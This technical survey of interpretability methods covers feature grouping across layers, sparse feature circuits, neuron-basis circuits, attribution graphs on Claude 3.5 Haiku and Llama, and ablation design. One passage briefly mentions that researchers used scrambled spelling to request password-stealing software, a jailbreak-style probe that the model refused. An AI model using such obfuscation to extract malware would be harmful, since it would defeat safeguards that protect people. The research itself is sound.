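Suppose one feature has an activation of 40 on "China", a feature in the next layer has an activation of 3 on "China", and both are zero on every other token. One list of activations is an exact multiple of the other, so $\rho$ is 1 and the method links the features regardless of what they represent. In a 32-token prompt, if one feature fires at 10 on "China" only and the other fires at 10 on "China" and 3 on another token, $\rho$ is 0.96 and the method still links them. If the second feature fires at 10 on both tokens, $\rho$ drops to 0.70 and the method does not link them.

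The method groups strong features that peak on the same token, and "China" occurs only once in the prompt. The worked examples provide some control, since a feature for countries in general should also fire on "Peru" and so would not join the China group. But a feature for anything else that distinguishes China from the other words in the prompt could join it.

Deng and colleagues found the same group of features for China from prompts about its capital and its currency. They define each country's group as the features shared across all three relations, which removes some features that were included by accident. However, all three prompts mention China once, after the same three example countries, so they confirm the group less independently than three unrelated texts would. The steering results are better evidence because they come from a different prompt format. Even so, ablating or amplifying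 a whole group does not show that every feature in it contributes.

A discarded experiment on animals illustrates that orderly groups of features do not necessarily control a model's output. The groups for an animal's class, order and family were generally nested, each containing the one before, and clustering the family groups reproduced much of the real taxonomy. But Gemma 2 2B could not answer the experiment's questions reliably, and steering with these groups worked poorly.

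The researchers also chose the groups partly by hand. Automatic labels were little help, because none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some groups for "beautiful" included features labelled as about Scotland. For countries, the researchers chose groups whose ablation changed the top answers in the expected way. In the other tasks, no single group did this, so they merged several. The selection therefore favoured groups with the kind of effect the steering tests then measured.

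Deng and colleagues reply that they aimed to automate how groups are extracted, and that choosing among the few groups with large effects was relatively simple. They propose replacing the manual choice with a rule that takes the high-impact groups recurring across all prompts for a concept and keeps the features those groups share. They leave this to future work. They used small tasks because the number of possible replacements grows quickly with the number of concepts, and they consider their examples representative.

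The 1 per cent limit on how often a feature fires also excludes features that the model needs. In preliminary experiments, ablating the more frequent features made the output incoherent. The groups therefore only partly explain how the model answers, even on the country task.

### Whether the concept is spread over several features

Deng and colleagues compared each group with the single feature whose ablation had the largest effect. On country facts, the single feature succeeded 83 per cent of the time for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 per cent for the groups. They conclude that groups of features together represent each concept.

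The gain of 10 to 15 percentage points could have other explanations. A group acts in many layers and the single feature in only one, so if the group consists largely of copies of one concept in successive layers, its advantage could come from repeating the intervention. The single feature may also have been a poor choice for amplification, because the researchers selected it by ablation. Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that make the model write about it. The researchers also did not compare the group with a direction computed from raw activations, such as the difference between the average activations for prompts about China and Nigeria. The results therefore do not show that changing the answers requires SAE features.

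The method worked much less well with transcoders. Deng and colleagues lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7, skipped the frequency filter and found usable groups for only seven of the 11 words. Steering from one language to another succeeded 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for SAEs on the full set of words. On some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the most active transcoder features without changing the answer, so they suspect that the transcoders' error carries much of the relevant information. The method may also have had fewer copies of a persistent concept to link, because transcoders represent what each MLP block computes. The groups did contain the language features that other researchers had picked by hand.

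Evidence from a single layer avoids the problem of copies. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that fire for particular names in the name-completion task. Ablating one lowers the model's preference for its name, but ablating 15 together leaves the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts. The features therefore contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. The study attributes this to redundant pathways and a distributed code that the SAE only partly captures. But each feature prefers one name, so ablating 15 of them may have little effect on prompts that use other names.

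Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a clearer case of a meaning that depends on several features at once. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" both fire on "most of". The text tends to refer to a smaller share, as in "many of", when the "some of" feature is stronger, and to a larger share, as in "almost all of", when the "all of" feature is stronger. Neither feature alone distinguishes these cases. The researchers examined only activations, so they did not show that the model uses the combination.

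### Clusters from large collections of text

That example comes from a search for features that fire together across millions of tokens, which avoids the weakness of short prompts. Clarke and colleagues score each pair of features in a dictionary by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If one feature fires on 100 tokens, another on 80 and both on 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. They then drop links between low-scoring pairs until no cluster contains more than 200 features.

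In both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, most features did not belong to any cluster. The clusters also became smaller as the dictionaries grew wider, so some coactivation may occur because the SAE has too few features. A small dictionary might represent a red circle with one feature for "red" and one for "circle", while a larger one could have a single feature for "red circle".

Features for related concepts do not always fire together. One cluster in Gemma 2 2B responded to number words from "two" to "ten". It did not include the feature for "one", even though that feature's direction was the closest of any to the direction of a linear probe for number words. Clarke and colleagues suspect that feature absorption is the cause. More generally, coactivation is a poor way to group features for alternatives such as China and Nigeria, which seldom apply to the same token.

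Over longer stretches of text, coactivation mostly reflects the type of document. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues recorded which of the 16,000 features in a layer-12 Gemma 2 2B dictionary fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents. When they divided the features into three clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers.

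Li and colleagues then checked whether features in the same cluster also have similar decoder directions. The agreement between clusters based on coactivation and clusters based on direction was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier that predicted a feature's cluster from its direction beat the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations. With so many features, even moderate agreement would be far above chance, so these numbers rule out coincidence but do not measure how distinct the clusters are. They made no interventions, and a cluster covering a third of a dictionary is far too broad to explain a particular answer.

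*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links features in different layers of GPT-2 Small and adds checks that links from a single prompt lack. According to *analyzing how sae features evolve across a forward pass*, a post on the same work, the links for a prompt come from activations on many other prompts. Ablation showed that correlated features often, but not always, had a causal relationship.

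*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* examines whether one feature still helps to predict another after accounting for the remaining features. Suppose a feature for legal text drives both a feature for "plaintiff" and a feature for "court". The "plaintiff" and "court" features will correlate, but the link between them should disappear after accounting for the legal text feature. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* describes a procedure of this kind, which repeats the search on 30 random samples and keeps links that recur more often than in shuffled data. The resulting groups in Gemma Scope dictionaries are stable across samples, and neither similar decoder directions nor correlated raw activations explain them well.

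A stable group of features may not be a stable unit of meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes controlled changes to a text's meaning and compares the sets of features that fire before and after. How much the set changes does not match how much people judge the meaning to have changed.

### Grouping by joint effect

Researchers can also group units that influence the same predictions, rather than units that fire together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) do this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without an SAE. For each of ten million prompts, they use gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most affect the predicted token. They link neurons that appear in these lists together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then divide the network of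 links into groups.

They test the groups on another ten million prompts. A group passes on a prompt only if ablating it changes the prediction substantially and ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in the chosen layers does too. The prediction must also stay largely the same when the only neurons kept in those layers are the group and a few others that rank among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of prompts. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. A pass accounts only for the contribution of the tested layers, and the search considers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several positions.

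One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of these neurons while ablating most other MLP neurons in those layers. The average KL divergence from the normal prediction was 4.56 with none of the six neurons, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 0.06 with all of them. Removing any one neuron from the full group left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, so ablating them one at a time would make them all look unimportant. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

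## Connecting features into a circuit

Ablating a group of features tests whether they matter together, but does not show which features affect which others. A circuit adds these connections. Marks and colleagues find the connections by estimating causal effects over a set of prompts. A later method, the attribution graph, traces the computation on a single prompt.

### Nodes, edges and thresholds

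Marks and colleagues treat each SAE feature in Pythia-70M, at each token position, as a node that they can patch separately. They also treat each SAE error as a node. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but without them the circuit would lose whatever the SAEs missed, which is 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

The method then estimates each node's indirect effect on the output measure $m$ with integrated gradients, and drops every node whose effect is smaller than a threshold. When the researchers compute a feature's gradient, they hold the error fixed. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so if they recomputed it after raising a feature by 1, it would fall by exactly the amount the feature added to the reconstruction. The activation would then stay the same, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

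An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ stands for the part of $u$'s influence on $m$ that passes through $d$. Its estimated effect is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose patching raises a plural-noun feature $u$ from 0 to 4, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to a verb feature $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.3 to $m$. The edge from $u$ to $d$ then has an effect of 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 on $m$. If both features are in the residual stream, in successive layers, some of this effect may pass through the attention or MLP block between them, where other edges already count it. If 0.2 of the 0.5 passes through those blocks, the effect of the direct edge is 0.3 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.36. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

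The last step combines the results from many prompts. When all the prompts follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes, because the positions play different roles. For ordinary text, the method adds up a feature's effects over all positions, so the feature counts as one node.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average over the task's prompts and measure what is left of the behaviour:

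$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m(C)$ is the average output measure with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the value for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value for the empty circuit, with every node set to its average. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.83. The node averages come from prompts for the same task, so even the empty circuit contains the information that a verb should come next. The score therefore measures only what differs between prompts, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

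Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The 26 hand-picked attention heads in O'Neill and Bui's comparison would score above 1 on a formula like this, since they gave a larger logit difference than the whole model.

Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

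The best score is 0, meaning that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. If $m$ falls to 0.8 in the example above, completeness is 0.3/3.0 = 0.1. Backup components make both measures necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because the other head takes over when the circuit is ablated.

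### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb would come right after the subject, as in "The parents". In the harder ones, another noun comes between them, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". They found the circuits using one set of sentences and tested them on another. They scored the circuits only from layer 2 on, because components in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and these differ between the two sets.

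Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes also eliminated the model's performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The two counts are not quite comparable, because an error node is a vector of 512 numbers and a neuron is one number. The researchers therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did limited damage, but removing those of the residual-stream dictionaries severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. This means the residual-stream features lack some of the information that carries agreement through the model. The result on ablating a few nodes also held when all the errors stayed in place, so it does not depend on them.

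For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the node threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Early features detect whether "athlete" is singular or plural, and some later features promote matching verbs directly. Other features detect the start of the clause "that the managers like" and help move that information about "athlete" to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. More than 85 per cent of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", so the model handles the two structures in much the same way.

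That account is easy to follow, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Circuits of about this size explained most of the behaviour on average across the four kinds of sentence, so the share explained seems to vary widely from one kind to another.

Machine learning researchers found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave random features an average of 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Features with large effects on agreement scored 62.3, while the corresponding neurons scored 30.2.

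### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

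SHIFT finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, and a person then inspects its features and ablates those that are irrelevant to the task. The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of these 55 fires on words associated with women in women's biographies and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". The features they kept include one that fires on "RN" and "nurse". An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased data after the ablation.

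The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answer predicts gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
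| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT outperformed concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography using only its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "dissertation". With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. It also did at least as well as ablating the 55 features that an automatic search picked using balanced data, which SHIFT does not need.

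This is a practical success for features, though under favourable conditions, because the researchers judged the features themselves and knew which bias they had built into the data. A less familiar bias would be harder to recognise. They abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons, so those in the table come from an automatic search.

The same method can run without a chosen task. The researchers grouped passages of text by the model's internal state while it predicted the next word, and computed circuits for thousands of groups. Some groups that looked like one behaviour turned out to combine several. For example, the model uses one mechanism to predict "to" after verbs such as "remember" and another to predict it after the object in "They asked us". Evaluating circuits found this way remains an open problem.

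### Neurons inside the MLP block

The comparison with 1,500 neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the vectors that their SAEs reconstruct, which are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this was the wrong baseline. They use the neurons inside the MLP block, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix mixes them together.

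Suppose an MLP block has an inner neuron with an activation of 4 on plural subjects, while all its other inner neurons are at zero. If the second matrix multiplies this activation by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the block's output is (2, −2, 2, 2). A circuit of output coordinates needs four nodes to represent this, instead of the one needed in a circuit of inner neurons. In a real model, the output has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, each mixing contributions from every active inner neuron. Unlike the output coordinates, each inner neuron also has its own nonlinear function, which makes training more likely to align concepts with them.

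Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement study on Llama 3.1 8B, with the SAEs from Llama Scope. Using inner neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. When the researchers scored nodes with integrated gradients, these circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the nodes with RelP closed the gap, with about 200 neurons reaching near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

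RelP runs the model normally but changes the backward pass so that each nonlinear operation behaves like multiplication by a constant. It freezes the attention weights and the scale used in normalisation. SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP freezes this factor too. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient there is 1.09, so the input times the gradient is 2.18, which is more than the output. With the factor frozen, the gradient is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which equals the output.

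Llama's MLP blocks also multiply pairs of numbers, so RelP needs another rule. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 2, with a product of 6. The gradient is 2 for the 3 and 3 for the 2. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives both a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so they add up to the product. Without this rule, scores would double each time a path went through an MLP block. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The researchers used these approximations only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

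These results weaken the earlier evidence that small circuits require SAE features. The 1,500 neurons were coordinates with no particular reason to be meaningful, and choosing better neurons removed most of the disadvantage even before the scoring method changed. The pattern also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where circuits of inner neurons were far smaller than those of MLP outputs and competitive with those of Gemma Scope features. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

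The figure of 200 neurons is not directly comparable with the count of under 100 nodes from Marks and colleagues. The 200-neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running, and the score measures how much of the MLP blocks' contribution survives. Marks and colleagues included nodes from attention, MLP blocks and the residual stream in one circuit. The models also differ greatly in size and design, and nobody has shown that inner neurons do equally well in Pythia-70M. Agreement may also be an easy case. When Shilov and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 MLP neurons in the same Llama model, the groups passed on only about a tenth of ordinary prompts.

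A small circuit can still be hard to read. One of the most important neurons for agreement responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively to what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The sign of its activation separates the two roles, but a reader has to keep track of both. Arora and colleagues did not collect human ratings of inner neurons or repeat the SHIFT experiment with them, so features may still make it easier to decide what to ablate.

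The connections are harder to simplify than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Attribution graphs

An edge between SAE features that passes through an MLP block may exist on one prompt but not on another. Transcoders avoid this problem because a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activation times a fixed weight.

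Dunefsky and colleagues use these contributions to build a circuit backwards. They start from the feature they want to explain, rank the earlier features and attention heads by their contributions to it, and keep the top few. They repeat this for each of those, keeping only the strongest paths at every step, and then merge the paths into one graph. The weights alone also show which input tokens would activate a feature most. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, these were endings of mainly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

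Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend this approach to cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct each MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. Replacing all the MLP blocks with these reconstructions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

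A substitute that disagrees half the time is a poor guide, so they correct it for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they have in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. An attribution graph describes this corrected version. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

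$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$'s decoder directions to $t$'s encoder direction through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals, and −0.4 from an error node. Its input is 2.8, and if that is above its threshold, the feature fires at 2.8.

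Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the three inputs become 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. If the "Austin" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to the final token's logit, the Texas feature has an influence of 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.33 by this route. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, this expression adds up the routes of every length:

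$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

On one prompt for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default pruning left 55. The remaining features explained a 0.87 share of the important nodes' inputs after light pruning and 0.70 after the default. Ameisen and colleagues call this share completeness, and higher is better. It is a different quantity from the completeness of a sparse feature circuit.

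Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. For a prompt that asks for a country by analogy ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:"), separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. Cross-layer transcoders also trace more of the influence on the output back to the input tokens instead of stopping at an error node. On one example prompt, the share was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders. But merging features across layers can hide real steps. The merged graph for the analogy leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the separate transcoders showed.

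Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder beat neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison was also unfair to neurons. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons whose activation was above a fixed level, although a weakly active neuron can have a large effect, and they did not try tracing with all the neurons and a gradient-based score. Arora and colleagues ran that test on an example that researchers at Anthropic had already traced with a cross-layer transcoder.

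### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out the state first.

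After grouping related features by hand, the researchers found that Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate features that promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes capitals in general, and this group also promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

The researchers then tested the groups in the original model by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most direct test of the intermediate step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas",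 and the model answered "Sacramento".

Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through the inner neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above their threshold. They used automatic descriptions to pick out 23 of these and sort them into six groups, four for the word "capital", the word "state", Dallas and Texas, and two for promoting capitals and promoting "Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

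For most of the 50 such questions tested, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single inner neuron can therefore play an interpretable role in a multi-step computation.

The agreement between the two studies is striking because they used different models and different kinds of node. However, it is weaker evidence than a blind confirmation would be, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to expect and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons. Some descriptions also fit loosely. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds mainly to words that end in "un". The transcoder study also relied on manual grouping, although the researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions.

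Addition allows a second comparison between features and neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, some features handle the last digits while others estimate the approximate size of the sum, and the two paths combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 didn't fit this pattern as well, since the model answered 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose attribution scores track each possible last digit of the sum. So tracing does not require a learned dictionary, at least for these tasks.

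### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

The largest gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" directly to the answer, because the frozen attention heads copy it. It omits the interesting part, which is why the heads attend to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question without explaining how the model determined that option B was right.

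Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, as Kissane and colleagues had done for one path in GPT-2 Small. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate. Fewer than half as many were enough when they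 froze the attention of the remaining heads.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to features that mark a correct answer. But with SAEs, the links through MLP blocks once again depend on the prompt. The method also explains the score of one position at a time, although a head's attention to a position depends on how its score compares with all the others.

Errors can hide a computation completely. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The dictionary was probably trained on little text of this kind.

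A graph also shows only active features, so it misses cases where the model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" reveals them, but a researcher would need to suspect what was missing to choose that comparison.

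Feature splitting makes it hard to apply a circuit found on one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features in larger dictionaries were even more specialised. Grouping features by hand helps within a prompt, but each new prompt may activate a different subset of the group.

Even a graph with few errors describes the corrected replacement model, which can reach the same output as the original in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same small change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over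 subsequent layers, so long paths are less trustworthy than short ones. Some interventions in these studies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

Researchers outside Anthropic can check many of these claims on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a public library for doing so. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also takes images as input. The paper uses a separate transcoder for each layer and still relies on human experts to turn each graph into a final circuit.

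## Testing whether the component does what is claimed

Ablating a component can damage a behaviour even if the component does not do what the researcher thinks it does. Ablating a large enough part of any model damages everything the model does, and a feature may respond to a word that usually accompanies a concept rather than to the concept itself. Each test below rules out one such alternative explanation.

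| Test | The component passes if | Failure suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation against a matched random set | ablating it does clearly more damage | any set of that size would do |
| Sufficiency | the behaviour survives without the rest | something outside it also matters |
| Effect on unrelated tasks | other tasks barely change | it is general machinery |
| Recurrence across examples | mostly the same parts matter on each prompt | the list mixes several mechanisms |
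| Held-out and reworded prompts | the result follows the meaning, not the wording | it tracks particular words |
| Same pipeline on a randomised dictionary | the trained dictionary scores clearly higher | the score comes from the method |

### What replaces the component

An ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the choice of value affects what the test measures. The replacement can be zero, the activation's average over a reference set of prompts, or the activation's value on a paired prompt that differs only in the property under study. The last option, called counterfactual ablation, is a form of activation patching.

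Suppose an attention head writes 5 along some direction when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, for an average of 3 over equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the output measure, which tracks how strongly the model prefers plural verbs, equals half of what the head writes. On a plural prompt, zero ablation lowers the measure by 2.5, mean ablation by 1 and counterfactual ablation by 2. Now suppose the head instead writes 3 on every prompt, perhaps to signal that a verb comes next. Zero ablation lowers the measure by 1.5, while mean and counterfactual ablation change nothing. Zero ablation would make this head look relevant to agreement, although it carries no information about whether the subject is plural.

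*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A head or MLP block may never output anything close to zero, in which case setting its output to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training. Zero is more natural for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens. If the mean is used instead, its value depends on the reference set. A feature that fires at 10 on 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text averages 0.1 over that text, but could average close to 10 over the prompts of a task that always activates it.

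The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with both, and the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons.

### What happens to the SAE error

Ablating an SAE feature also requires deciding whether to keep the SAE error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the experimenter replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature, this removes the error too. Suppose the output measure is 4.0 in a normal run, 2.5 with the full reconstruction, and 2.3 with the reconstruction minus one feature. Comparing 2.3 with 4.0 gives an effect of 1.7, but 1.5 of that comes from removing the error and only 0.2 from removing the feature.

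Keeping the error in place avoids this mistake but can hide a real effect. If a concept adds 3 to the output measure, with 2 captured by the dictionary and 1 carried by the error, ablating the features leaves 1. That may be enough for the model to answer correctly, and the concept would then look unnecessary. Dropping the error can also hide an effect, because ablating a feature cannot damage a behaviour that the reconstruction has already destroyed.

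Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use two interventions that separate these cases. If $a$ is the activation, $\hat{a}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{a}$ its average over the task's prompts, they are

$$a \to \hat{a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \to \bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$$

Replacing the activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat{a}$ drops the error and tests whether the dictionary is sufficient for the task. The other replacement keeps only the average and the error. If the model can still do the task after this second replacement, the error carries the required information, and no feature in the dictionary can be necessary.

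### Comparing with a matched random set

Some features fail before any comparison with a random set. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so a partial expression needed a definite number of further expressions to complete it. An SAE trained on the first layer's output had a feature that fired when exactly one more expression was needed.

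If the model used this feature to count, forcing it to a high value should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues set the feature to zero and to plus and minus its largest observed value. Their examples needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced the correct number every time. In a small artificial version of English, changing a feature that fired only on adjectives had essentially no effect on the model's grammar or on how many adjectives it wrote.

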